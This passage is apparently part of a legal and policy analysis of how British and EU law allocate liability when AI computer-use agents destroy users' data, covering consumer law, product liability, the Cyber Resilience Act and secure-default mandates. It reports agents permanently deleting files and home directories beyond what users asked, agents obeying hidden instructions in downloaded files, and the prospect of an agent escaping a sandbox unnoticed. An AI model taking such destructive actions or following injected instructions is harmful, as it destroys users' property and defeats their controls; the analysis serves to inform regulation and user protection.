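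## British and European law: who bears the loss when an agent destroys data

The FTC can make a company change its default settings. But according to the FTC's summary of its settlement with ASUS, customers whose files had leaked received no money. British and European law let consumers bring their own claims. The United Kingdom has had a rule since 2015 on software that damages a customer's files. From 9 December 2026, European Union law will make software companies liable for destroying private data even if they were not careless. Neither law was written with computer-use agents in mind, so parts of this section are educated guesses about what a court would decide.

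Suppose Anna, who lives in Manchester, pays £20 a month for an agent and asks it to sort a folder of family photographs by year. The agent copies only some of the photographs into new folders, does not detect the error, and permanently deletes all the originals. Anna has no backup. A data recovery firm charges her £600 and gets back some of the missing photographs.

### The British rule on damaged files

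Section 46 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* gives Anna a remedy if four conditions hold:

1. A trader supplied digital content to her under a contract.
2. The content damaged a device or other digital content.
3. The damaged device or content belongs to her.
4. The damage would not have occurred if the trader had used reasonable care and skill.

The trader must then repair the damage or make "an appropriate payment". According to the government's explanatory notes on the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, the section also covers content supplied free of charge under a contract. A person on an agent's free plan could therefore rely on the section.

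The fourth condition is the hardest to prove. Anna has to identify something the company should have done, because even a careful company can sell an agent that deletes the wrong files. Under the notes, care is judged by the standards of the profession, so a trader that caused damage by leaving out a precaution other traders take will probably fall short. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their checks on dangerous deletion commands in 2026, which makes it harder for a competitor to defend having none. But the same standard can protect a company whose agent erases files instead of moving them to the trash, if most other agents do the same.

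Anna's photographs may not meet the second condition. The Act defines digital content as data "produced and supplied in digital form", and nobody supplied the photographs to Anna, since she took them herself. A company could therefore argue that section 46 protects the films she has bought but not her own photographs, though a court might well reject such a narrow reading.

Anna might recover her £600, which is easy to justify, but little or nothing for the photographs that are gone for good. Those photographs have almost no market value, and according to the notes, the section is meant to limit the types of loss a consumer can claim. English courts also award money for disappointment in only a few kinds of contract case, such as ruined holidays.

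Because Anna pays for the agent, she may have a better claim under section 34, which requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality. Quality includes safety. Anna would not have to show that anyone was careless. A court would consider what a reasonable person would expect, given the price and the company's advertising. Reasonable people expect some bugs in new software, but probably not the loss of their family photographs. The usual remedies are repair, replacement or a price reduction, which would not help Anna much, but the Act also lets her claim ordinary damages for breach of contract.

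People who use a free agent generally don't have this second claim. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* allows a minister to extend its rules on quality to other contracts if consumers are suffering significant detriment.

### Is an agent content or a service?

The app on Anna's computer is digital content. The AI model runs on the company's servers and generates new commands for each job. This is more like hiring someone to sort the photographs, which would make it a service. But each command is data that the servers produce and send in digital form, so it could count as digital content.

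If a court treated the agent as a service, Anna would lose the claim about satisfactory quality and would have to prove carelessness, because section 49 of the Act requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill. A sensible lawyer would still argue both versions, because section 49 applies whatever was damaged, so it would no longer matter whether Anna's own photographs count as digital content.

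### The Competition and Markets Authority

Anna could also complain to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer and competition regulator. On 9 March 2026 it published two papers on AI agents.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is guidance for businesses. Its main rule is that a business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The examples include agents that process refunds, answer customers' questions and run marketing campaigns. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses Anna a refund, the shop is responsible.

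Anna's agent doesn't fit this pattern, because it works for her. The better reading is that the vendor supplies the agent as its product and owes her fair treatment as a customer. Taken literally, though, the comparison with an employee might suggest that she is responsible for what the agent did, because she gave it the job. The guidance comes closest to the better reading in its example of a price comparison service that uses an agent to find deals, but there the CMA is concerned with accurate and complete results, not with damage to the customer's property.

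The research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), includes a case study of an agent that manages a consumer's shopping, subscriptions and household finances. The CMA suggests several safeguards that would have helped Anna:

- a warning before irreversible decisions
- mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions
- detailed logs of what the agent did
- clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions

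The CMA calls these safeguards illustrative, so a vendor that lacks them hasn't broken the law for that reason alone. The case study covers the risks of bad deals, hidden limitations and biased recommendations, but not lost files. The CMA also says it doesn't want "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of this market.

The CMA does have strong powers where a company breaks existing law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it decide that a company has broken certain consumer laws without first going to court. According to the guidance, it can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may force it to compensate consumers. The Act also prohibits misleading customers. If Anna's vendor had advertised that the agent always asks before it deletes anything, the CMA could act on that promise and Anna wouldn't have to sue. It is much less clear what the CMA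 could do about a dangerous default setting that the vendor had described honestly.

### The new European directive

If Anna lived in Munich, she could instead rely on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. It makes a manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful.

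The opening recitals of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) aren't binding, but they help courts interpret its articles. They say that software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that a company providing an AI system counts as a manufacturer. This avoids the difficulty in British law over content and services.

The Directive also lists the destruction of data as a type of damage, and its recitals give the example of "digital files deleted from a hard drive". Compensation includes the cost of recovering the files. If Anna had kept a backup she could restore for free, she would normally have no financial loss to claim.

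The Directive does not cover the loss of data used even partly for professional purposes. If Anna sold some of her photographs through a picture agency, she could not claim for those. A damaged laptop that she used for both work and family would still be covered, because physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. The developer Sebastien Guillemot, who lost 700 gigabytes of data to Claude Code, could not have claimed for the week's work among those files.

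Compensation for sentimental value is also limited under the Directive, which covers non-material losses only as far as national law allows compensation for them. German law generally limits this to harm such as injury to a person's body, health or freedom, so Anna would probably be compensated for her recovery costs but not for the photographs that are still missing. The European law makes it easier for her to win, but it may not make the vendor pay much more for the loss of irreplaceable pictures.

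The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses their AI agent causes. If Anna's agent had paid the wrong person, the Directive would not have helped her. It also doesn't cover the theft of copies of files, such as the loan estimate in PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, which remains a matter for data protection law.

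### When and where the directive applies

The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only those marketed after 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this in May to "after 8 December". Earlier products stay under the old law, so the Directive does not apply to the people whose files Codex deleted in July.

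"Placed on the market" is a vague test for software that changes every few weeks. An update brings an older product under the new rules only if it is a substantial modification. Unless safety law sets another threshold, this means that the update changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. An update that let a chatbot delete files might qualify, but a bug fix wouldn't. In early cases, the parties will probably dispute which version of the agent was running and when the company first supplied it.

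Member states must also write the Directive into national law. Germany has done so, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the first court decisions to settle when a software error leads to compensation. Austria is late. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and consultation ended on 12 November, but there was still no government bill by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

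A consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, someone in Vienna may have to rely on an act from 1988. Lawyers disputed whether the old rules covered software. The 1988 act also makes people bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, which would exclude most of a claim like Anna's. The new rules abolish this threshold.

### When an agent is defective

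A product is defective under the Directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large can expect, so it doesn't matter whether Anna was unusually trusting. But a court must consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and the needs of the group it was meant for.

These factors make the user's technical skill part of the test. If a vendor sells an agent to programmers, the public can reasonably expect them to understand a warning about shell commands. If it advertises the same agent to families, a court could find it defective for letting the model permanently delete pictures after a prompt few parents could understand.

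Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The recitals mention mistakes people make through lack of concentration, and approval fatigue is much the same. A vendor that has measured how rarely its customers refuse permission prompts, as Anthropic has, would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a customer approving one carelessly.

Warnings also protect vendors less than they do in the United States, where a clear warning before use would considerably weaken an FTC case. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make "an otherwise defective product" safe. They still matter because they are part of how the company presents the product and can affect what the public expects. "This agent may make mistakes" would give a vendor little protection. A "Use copies only" notice shown when the customer connects a folder would give more, particularly if the app offered to make the copies.

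Vendors can fairly reply that most people know AI systems make mistakes, and that a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. Cowork's virtual machine therefore doesn't prove that every agent without one is defective. A vendor also escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but this defence would be difficult to use for an agent released in December 2026, after a year of reported deletions. Vendors can't rely on the model's unpredictability either, since under the recitals, a manufacturer is responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

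If a vendor breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that happened, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, could eventually supply such rules.

### Free software

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If Anna had installed OpenClaw from a volunteer project, she would probably have no claim against its developers. The result would be much the same under British law, because section 46 requires a contract with a trader.

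An agent doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free. A company is still liable if it gives the agent away as part of its business, or if it takes personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, thinks a free tool on a company's website probably wouldn't be exempt either.

A business that builds a product from free software is liable for defects in that software. A customer who pays a company for a hosted version of OpenClaw could therefore claim against that company. A beginner who installs the same software at home from an online guide would have no such claim. The beginner might try to claim against the company that supplied the AI model, but that company would reply that the model only generated the command that destroyed the data, and that OpenClaw ran it without a sandbox.

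The exemption serves a good purpose, because few volunteers would publish software if they could lose their savings when it deleted someone's data. But it also leaves people who have to isolate the agent themselves with the weakest legal claim if that isolation fails.

### What the companies' terms say

Providers try to limit their liability by contract. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded in May that Anthropic supplied its services, outputs and "actions" on an "as is" basis, without warranties of any kind. The word "actions" extends the clause to what Claude does as an agent, as well as what it writes.

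Anthropic also limits its liability to the greater of $100 and the fees a customer paid in the last 12 months, according to ConductAtlas. At £20 a month, Anna's limit would be £240, less than half of what she paid the recovery firm. xAI's consumer terms for Grok contain a similar limit of the fees paid or $100, according to Loyal Agents, a project that compares how AI providers allocate risk. Anthropic's customers also promise that they have all the rights and permissions needed for Claude to take actions.

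Europeans may have different terms. The dollar limit probably comes from Anthropic's terms for other countries, since its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for Europe are a contract with its Irish company. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* likewise cover individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. ConductAtlas places OpenAI's $100 limit in an addendum for business users, so it may not apply to Anna.

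If a company did use such clauses against her, the law would override several of them.

| Clause | Anna in Manchester | Anna in Munich |
|---|---|---|
| No warranties | Cannot remove her right to satisfactory quality (content) or reasonable care (service) | Cannot remove liability for a defect |
| Limit of a year's fees or $100 | Not binding on a claim about quality; must be fair in other claims | Not binding on a claim under the Directive |
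| The user is responsible for what the agent does | Must be fair | Cannot shift liability for a defect, though her own fault may reduce the payment |
| The user has the rights needed for the agent's actions | Probably stands | Probably stands |

The fairness test in section 62 of the British Consumer Rights Act applies to claims under section 46. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind Anna. A company that chose the default settings, trained the model and kept the logs would find it hard to justify a clause that makes her responsible for everything the agent does, but easier to justify one that makes her responsible for the instructions she gives.

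If the agent is a service, the Act lets the company limit its liability, but not to less than the price Anna paid. A limit of a year's fees seems to have been written with rules like this in mind. It might be allowed if she had been a customer for only a year, though she could still argue that it is unfair.

In European law, Article 15 of the Directive prohibits contracts from limiting liability to the injured person, and the recitals also rule out financial ceilings in national law. These rules cover only claims under the Directive. A freelancer who lost clients' files would have to sue on other grounds, where the company's terms might still limit its liability.

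### If Anna had chosen full access

So far Anna has left the settings alone. Suppose instead that the agent normally runs in a sandbox, but she got tired of its questions and chose "Full access" from a menu. The agent then deleted photographs in a folder it could not otherwise have reached.

A Munich court would consider her choice twice, first when deciding whether the agent was defective. The company could argue that a product with a safe default met the public's expectations and that Anna removed the protection herself. She could reply that this was a foreseeable use, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's own findings show that many people do the same.

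Even if the court found the agent defective, it could reduce or refuse Anna's compensation because of her own fault. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. Whether choosing full access was negligent would depend on what the company told her, and she could learn little from a menu entry with a harmless-sounding name. If the court held her one-third responsible for a loss of €600, she would receive €400.

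The company might also argue that she was negligent not to have a backup. The recitals don't settle this, because they mention backups only to explain that a person who has one may have suffered no loss. The company's argument would be stronger if the app had reminded her to make a copy before it started.

A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the compensation the company owes. If the agent was defective because it obeyed hidden instructions in a downloaded file, the company could not deduct the attacker's share. This matters for prompt injection because the attacker will usually be impossible to find.

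British law is less explicit, because section 46 doesn't mention the consumer's own fault. Anna's choice would still probably affect whether the company's carelessness caused the damage. A vendor would have a good defence if it made the sandbox the default and explained clearly what full access does, and a weaker one if it gave full access a friendly name that hid the consequences.

### Proving the claim

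The table compares what Anna would have to show for a claim under section 46 with a claim under the Directive.

| | Section 46 | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | To a device or digital content that belongs to her | Loss of data that she doesn't use for work |
| The company's failure | Lack of reasonable care and skill | A defect; carelessness is irrelevant |
| Cause | Reasonable care would have prevented the damage | The defect caused the damage, which the court may presume |
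| Time limit | Six years in England, five in Scotland | Three years from when she knew or should have known, and normally no more than ten years in all |

In either country, she first has to prove what she lost, and the deletion has destroyed some of the evidence. Thumbnails, pictures attached to old messages and the agent's record of its commands might all help. She should save the session record before doing anything else.

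The Directive helps her with the rest. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form she can understand. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must also presume a defect, the causal link or both if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and Anna shows that the point in question is likely. Under the recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company may try to disprove each presumption.

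She may not need to go that far. A court must presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, and the recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes photographs when asked to sort them by year comes close to this. If she had typed "clean up this folder", the company could argue that she had asked for some files to be deleted, and the dispute would be about which ones.

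For losses outside the Directive, such as work files or money sent to the wrong account, claimants generally have to use national contract or negligence law. The European Union proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to try again.

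### Why small losses seldom reach court

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. In England, Anna could claim her £600 through the small claims procedure, which handles most claims up to £10,000 and is meant for people without lawyers. But even if she won, she would usually have to pay her own lawyer, and a few hours of advice could cost more than £600. To prove carelessness, she might also need an expert to explain what a competent agent company would have done.

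The company has little reason to pay quickly. Under section 46, it must pay within 14 days of agreeing that the customer is entitled to the money. If it disagrees or doesn't answer, the customer has to sue. A company that expects very few customers to sue can refuse most claims at little risk, or privately pay customers who persist. A private payment leaves no judgment for later customers to rely on. There seems to be no public count of section 46 claims, so it is hard to say how often companies do either.

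The Directive's rules on evidence make a claim easier to prove, but they don't make going to court less trouble. The photographs matter most to Anna, but they are still the part of her loss for which she is least likely to get money. Many people in her position would pay the recovery firm, cancel the subscription and take no legal action.

Group claims could make small losses worth pursuing. The Directive allows them under the EU's rules on representative actions, in which a consumer organisation sues on behalf of many people. They work best when everyone suffered the same harm in the same way, but deletions by agents vary a great deal. One customer may have given the agent full access, another may have approved a misleading prompt, and a third may have had a backup. A default setting that applied to all of them would be the easiest thing to challenge together. In Britain, the CMA could investigate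 such a setting without waiting for anyone to sue, if it could show a breach of consumer law.

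## Laws that require secure defaults, and the case for extending them to agents

People can sue over lost files only after losing them, and most people with small losses never do. A law can instead require companies to supply their products in a safe state. Britain and the European Union both have such laws for digital products. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to keep hackers out, so it is uncertain how well they would protect people from an agent that deletes its owner's photographs.

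### The British ban on shared default passwords

ICAEW's *New laws to bolster smart device security* reports that the 2016 Mirai attack compromised 300,000 smart products with weak security and used them to attack major internet services. It also cites an investigation by the consumer group Which? that found 2,684 attempts in one week to guess weak default passwords on five devices.

Britain responded with a narrow rule, in force since 29 April 2024. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires manufacturers to give each product its own password or let the user choose one. Manufacturers can't generate these passwords with a counter ("password1", "password2") or take them from public information. The rule applies once a product leaves its factory state, so a router can still arrive with a standard password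 if the setup makes the customer replace it.

ASUS would have had to change the setup of its routers, which came with "admin" as both username and password. Its customers would have been safer without learning anything about passwords, and an inspector could check compliance by setting up two routers. But the ban on guessable passwords covers only those the manufacturer supplies, so a product could comply even if it let its user choose the single letter "a", as OpenClaw once did.

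The password rule wouldn't apply to OpenClaw anyway. According to the government's guidance, *Regulations*, the law covers consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network, but not desktop computers, laptops or tablets without a mobile connection, unless they are designed exclusively for children under 14. The password rule applies to software only if it comes with a covered product or the product needs it. An agent that someone installs on a laptop is therefore outside the law on both counts. The guidance lists no exception for free software, presumably because the law regulates devices and not programs as such.

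Manufacturers must also publish how to report security problems and how long they will provide updates. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* puts the penalty for serious breaches at £10 million or 4 per cent of the company's revenue. The government exempted several types of vehicle in February 2025. Since 4 December 2025, the amended regulations have also accepted Japanese and Singaporean security labels as proof of compliance. The official text listed no further amendments as of September 2026.

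### The European duty to supply secure defaults

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is much broader. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and requires manufacturers to supply them "with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset the product to its original state. The only exception is for a product tailor-made for a business customer, if that customer agrees. European Commission staff explain in *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) that plug-ins and minor adjustments don't make a product tailor-made. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the duty by connecting its standard agent to an employer's calendar.

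The Act entered into force in December 2024, but the duty on defaults applies only from 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt unless they are substantially modified. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

On 27 July 2026 the Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, a provision linking the EU's AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act became applicable on 2 August. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to high-risk AI systems, which would not normally include an agent that tidies folders.

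Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July guidance, explains that software must reach the user's side to count as a product, so software that runs only on a company's servers generally does not count. But if an installed app depends on its manufacturer's servers, the processing there counts as part of the product.

Free software is usually outside the Act if nobody makes money from it. A foundation or company that supports free software meant for commercial use may be an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and can't be fined. Software that is free to download can still be covered. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version, but the program helps to sell OpenAI's paid services, so it would probably count as commercial.

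The table applies these rules to the kinds of agent described so far. No authority has ruled on any of them.

| Agent | Would the Act probably apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Codex or Claude Code on a laptop | Yes | A company supplies installed software as part of its business |
| Cowork in the Claude desktop app | Yes, including the servers the app needs | The servers perform some of the app's functions |
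| An agent available only through a website | No | The user installs nothing |
| OpenClaw, installed from the free project | No, apart from possible duties for a steward | Nobody charges for it |
| A paid desktop app built on OpenClaw | Yes | The seller must also check the free components |
| OpenClaw on a host's servers, used through WhatsApp | Probably not | The host supplies a remote service |

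Customers who use the hosted version might be able to claim against the host after a loss under the new Product Liability Directive, but the Cyber Resilience Act probably wouldn't require the host to turn on the sandbox beforehand.

### Does "secure" cover an agent's own mistakes?

The Act clearly concerns attacks. Its recitals begin with cyberattacks, and Commission staff give two examples of secure defaults: a microcontroller with its network connections turned off and a cryptographic library with outdated methods disabled. Prompt injection fits the Act's focus because it requires an attacker.

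The Act's wording also supports a broader reading that covers accidents as well as attacks. Where the European Union meant only attacks, it specified an attacker. An "exploitable vulnerability" is one an adversary can use, and an "actively exploited" one requires a malicious actor. But the Act takes its definition of a cyber threat from a 2019 regulation, where the term includes "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could damage computer systems or harm their users. An agent deleting a home directory by mistake fits that definition. Annex I also requires products to protect data against changes "not authorised by the user", whoever makes them.

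The question is then what the user authorised. Matt Shumer never asked Codex to delete his home directory, so that deletion looks unauthorised. OpenAI could answer that he had given the agent full access to his files, but permission to access a file isn't permission to delete it. If someone types "clean up this folder" and the agent deletes the wrong drafts, the vendor could argue much more convincingly that the user authorised some deletion and the agent only chose badly what to delete.

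A court could reasonably find that the law covers overreach but not ordinary misunderstandings. But the Commission hasn't said so, and a vendor could argue that a cybersecurity law doesn't require software to work well. Manufacturers already face this question because, since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents, including those in older products, and must decide whether a mistaken deletion is one.

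Isolation that stops an injected instruction from deleting files outside the workspace also stops the agent from deleting them by mistake, so a duty aimed at attackers would protect people from many of the agent's own errors. Recoverable deletion mainly protects against mistakes inside the folder the user has chosen, so a vendor could more easily argue that the Act doesn't require it.

The user's technical skill also affects what counts as secure. According to the European Commission, the manufacturer of a tool meant only for professionals must still consider other possible users in its design and instructions. But the manufacturer isn't responsible for everything, and Commission staff give the example of a machine tool for trained workers that someone else rents out to untrained consumers. Coding agents fall somewhere between these cases, since anyone can download one and their vendors increasingly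 advertise similar products to office workers.

The staff also accept that a manufacturer may sometimes let users remove protections, for instance so that a product works with older systems. The manufacturer must then assess the risk, take measures against it and explain it. A full-access mode could therefore remain legal, but a menu entry with a friendly name might not meet those requirements.

### Regulating what the user sees

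Another way to regulate agents is through their user interfaces. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agent systems and identified six features that the law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls to interrupt the agent or take over from it
- a watch mode for sensitive sites
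- rules that the user can set
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a display of the sandbox and its condition

Regulators already set requirements for interfaces in other fields, such as an unsubscribe button in marketing e-mails. The researchers argue that such requirements also change the underlying software, because a company can't offer a working button without building the function behind it.

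The researchers would first require a display of the sandbox's condition, which they call its "health". This could include the sandbox's age and any evidence that the agent's activity has leaked out of it. Many vendors voluntarily show an agent's plan because customers find it useful, but few show the sandbox's health. A duty to show it would give vendors a reason to monitor it.

The researchers admit that nobody knows which measurements are best, or how to test a sandbox's strength without risking the damage it should prevent. With poor measurements, users could believe that a broken sandbox is working. An agent clever enough to escape might also leave no sign that the monitor recognises.

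Many users have a simpler problem, which is that the sandbox is off or doesn't cover what they think it covers. Software can show what the agent is able to change without measuring anything difficult. A display might read: "Can change: Holiday photos. Cannot change: anything else on this computer. Deleted files: cannot be recovered." An OpenClaw user who had copied the "non-main" setting would see that the main conversation still ran on the real computer. A green light marked "sandbox healthy" could have been accurate while Cowork deleted the Davidovs' photographs, because they were in a folder the agent was allowed to change.

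A display of the sandbox is worth requiring, but it can't replace the sandbox, because even a good display works only if people read it. Wang and colleagues compare permission prompts with browser security warnings, and users click past more than 90 per cent of those warnings. Feng and colleagues warn that people in watch mode may stop paying attention, and recommend testing the effects of interface rules on real users.

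### Do defaults change what people do?

The best general evidence on defaults is a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. It combined 58 studies, with a total of 73,675 participants, in which people chose between options, one of them preselected. The average effect of preselection was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

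Under a standard conversion, an effect of 0.68 means that making an option the default multiplies the odds of people choosing it by about 3.4. If half of people would opt in to something, about 77 per cent would keep it if it were the default. If only 10 per cent would opt in, about 28 per cent would keep it. The effects varied widely, however. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

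These findings apply only partly to agents. Ticking a box takes seconds, while building a virtual machine can take an afternoon, so the difference between opting in and opting out is probably larger for isolation than in most of these studies. But many of the studies concerned a single decision with few daily consequences. A sandbox can get in the way every day, and each interruption gives the user another reason to turn it off. The meta-analysis also measured choices, not the harm that followed from them.

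Google's experience with two-step verification is more informative about harm. Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap on the user's phone, as well as a password. In 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than one in ten active accounts used it, although Google had offered it for years. Google began enrolling people automatically in 2021. In February 2022 it reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people, and that the number of compromised accounts among them had fallen by half.

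This resembles vendor-supplied isolation, because the company did the work and the user only had to accept a small inconvenience. Google published no control group, though, so other causes could explain some of the fall. It also started with accounts that already had suitable recovery details, which were the easiest to convert. The comparison is weakest on usefulness, because two-step verification doesn't limit what people can do with their e-mail once they have logged in, but a sandbox may stop an agent from finishing its job.

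### A calculation for a million users

Suppose one million people use an agent on their own computers for a year. The numbers that follow are all invented to show how the comparison works.

Without isolation, 1,000 out of one million users lose files outside the folder where the agent was working. Isolation prevents 90 per cent of these losses. If users have to build it themselves, 5 per cent do so, which protects 50,000 people and prevents 45 losses, leaving 955.

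Now suppose the vendor supplies the isolation, and users can turn it off.

| Users who turn it off | Losses in the year | Fewer than with user-built isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | 810 |
| 20% | 280 | 675 |
| 50% | 550 | 405 |
| 80% | 820 | 135 |
| 95% | 955 | 0 |

The number of losses the default prevents, compared with user-built isolation, is:

*N* × *p* × *e* × (1 − *o* − *b*)

Here *N* is the number of users, *p* the yearly risk without isolation, *e* the share of losses that isolation prevents, *o* the share of users who opt out, and *b* the share who would have built isolation themselves. The default loses its advantage when *o* and *b* add up to 1. With 5 per cent of users building their own isolation, the default prevents more losses until 95 per cent turn it off. If easier tools raised *b* to 30 per cent, that threshold would fall to 70 per cent. The size of the risk changes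 how many losses the default prevents, but not the break-even point.

The calculation so far uses the same risk for every user, but the people who turn off the sandbox may well be those who use the agent most. If 20 per cent opt out but would account for half of all losses without the default, 550 losses remain instead of 280. Vendors should therefore measure how much work their agents do without a sandbox, as well as how many customers have turned it off. Anthropic's count of Claude Code sessions in bypass mode comes closer to this than a count of users would, but sessions also differ in length and risk.

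### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The calculation shows that a default can protect more people, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For agents, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone has to do the work of isolating the agent, or accept the losses.
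2. A vendor can build isolation once and supply it to everyone. Users each have to build their own.
3. The vendor also has better information, because it sees incident reports from many customers and knows how its model fails.
4. The duty should therefore fall on the vendor.

In the example, if the 50,000 people each spend three hours building their own isolation, they spend 150,000 hours in total, or roughly 80 working years, and protect only themselves. The vendor would need a very large team to spend that much time. The difference is even greater for non-technical users.

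The argument allows some duties to fall on users and operating system makers rather than the agent's vendor. Only the user knows which drafts are worthless and which are the last copy, and can often say so in a sentence. An expert who already runs the agent in a container may be able to protect that machine most easily, which is a good reason to let users opt out of the defaults. The operating system's maker may be better placed than the vendor or the user to keep older versions of files, since it controls the disk and can do this for every program.

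The third step is also less certain for free software, because a volunteer project may have no usage data, staff or income. The company that hosts OpenClaw or sells a ready-made version could be the one able to protect a beginner at the lowest cost. If the beginner downloads the software directly from the project, there may be no such company.

### Objections to a mandate

Lost usefulness is a serious objection to a safe default, even if each person loses very little. Suppose the sandbox in the example wastes ten minutes a year for each of the 800,000 people who keep it. That is about 133,000 hours for 675 fewer losses than with user-built isolation, or almost 200 hours of other people's time for each loss prevented. Many people would give 200 hours to get back 15 years of photographs, but few would for a folder of downloads.

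Secure defaults should rarely interrupt users. If they took one minute of each user's time a year, users would spend about 20 hours in total for each loss prevented. A well-designed sandbox can even save time, as Claude Code's did by reducing permission prompts. But the early Windows sandbox for Codex damaged other software, and a legal duty that forced vendors to release a sandbox like that in a hurry could do more harm than good.

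Users may also turn the protection off, as many did for convenience with Codex. The calculation shows that a default still helps even if many users do this. Regulators could limit the problem by requiring full access to end with the session, so that a person who needs it for one job doesn't keep it for a year. Experts would find this irritating, so a vendor could let them make the change permanent in a configuration file, which is easy for a programmer and unlikely to happen by accident.

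False reassurance is harder to dismiss. People who believe the agent is safe may stop making backups or give it riskier work. In the example with a 20 per cent opt-out rate, the default would do worse than user-built isolation only if this behaviour made the underlying losses more than about 3.4 times as frequent. That seems unlikely for files outside the working folder, which the sandbox protects even if the user is careless, but quite plausible for files inside it, which the sandbox does not protect. When the user connects the folder, the vendor should therefore say plainly what remains exposed.

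Small companies and free projects could struggle with the costs. The European Union partly addresses this by making authorities consider a company's size when they set fines, and by exempting non-commercial free software. Small companies can also use the sandboxes that operating systems already provide. But an exemption for volunteers also exempts OpenClaw, whose users have the least protection by default. Removing the exemption could end projects that people value, and authorities could hardly enforce the duty against anonymous volunteers abroad. A better compromise would be to keep the exemption but apply the full duty to anyone who sells, hosts or pre-installs the software for consumers. People who install the software themselves would still be unprotected.

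Rules can also become outdated quickly. Cowork's control loop moved out of its virtual machine within months of the launch, and a law that required "the whole agent" to run inside one would have prohibited a change that made the product more reliable. Britain's password rule is precise and easy to check, but it covers only one weakness and would become irrelevant if devices stopped using passwords. The European duty to make products "secure" can apply to products nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't specify what manufacturers must build.

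Regular reviews are too slow to solve this problem alone. The British government must publish its first review by April 2029, five years after the rules took effect, and the European Commission must report on its Act by December 2030. A duty could instead specify a result, such as that the agent must be unable to change files outside the folders the user has chosen, unless the user deliberately widens its access. A vendor could meet this duty with a sandbox, a virtual machine or something new, and an inspector could test it by asking the agent to delete a file outside those folders.

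### Other ways to get the same protection

Lawmakers have several alternatives to a mandate, and can combine them with one.

| Approach | What a user gets without doing anything | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required safe default | Isolation that is already on | Does little for files the agent may change |
| Voluntary technical standard | Protection if the vendor adopts it | The riskiest vendors may not |
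| Security label | Nothing directly | Buyers have to notice and understand it |
| Liability | A possible claim after a loss | Few people sue over small losses |
| Required undo or backup | A way to recover deleted files | Can't recall an e-mail or a stolen document |

Standards work best as a supplement to a legal duty. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, following an official European standard is voluntary, but manufacturers that follow one correctly are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Regulators can also update a standard more easily than an act. However, work on the standards is running late. The act applies from December 2027, and a timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists further standards for 30 October 2027, only six weeks earlier.

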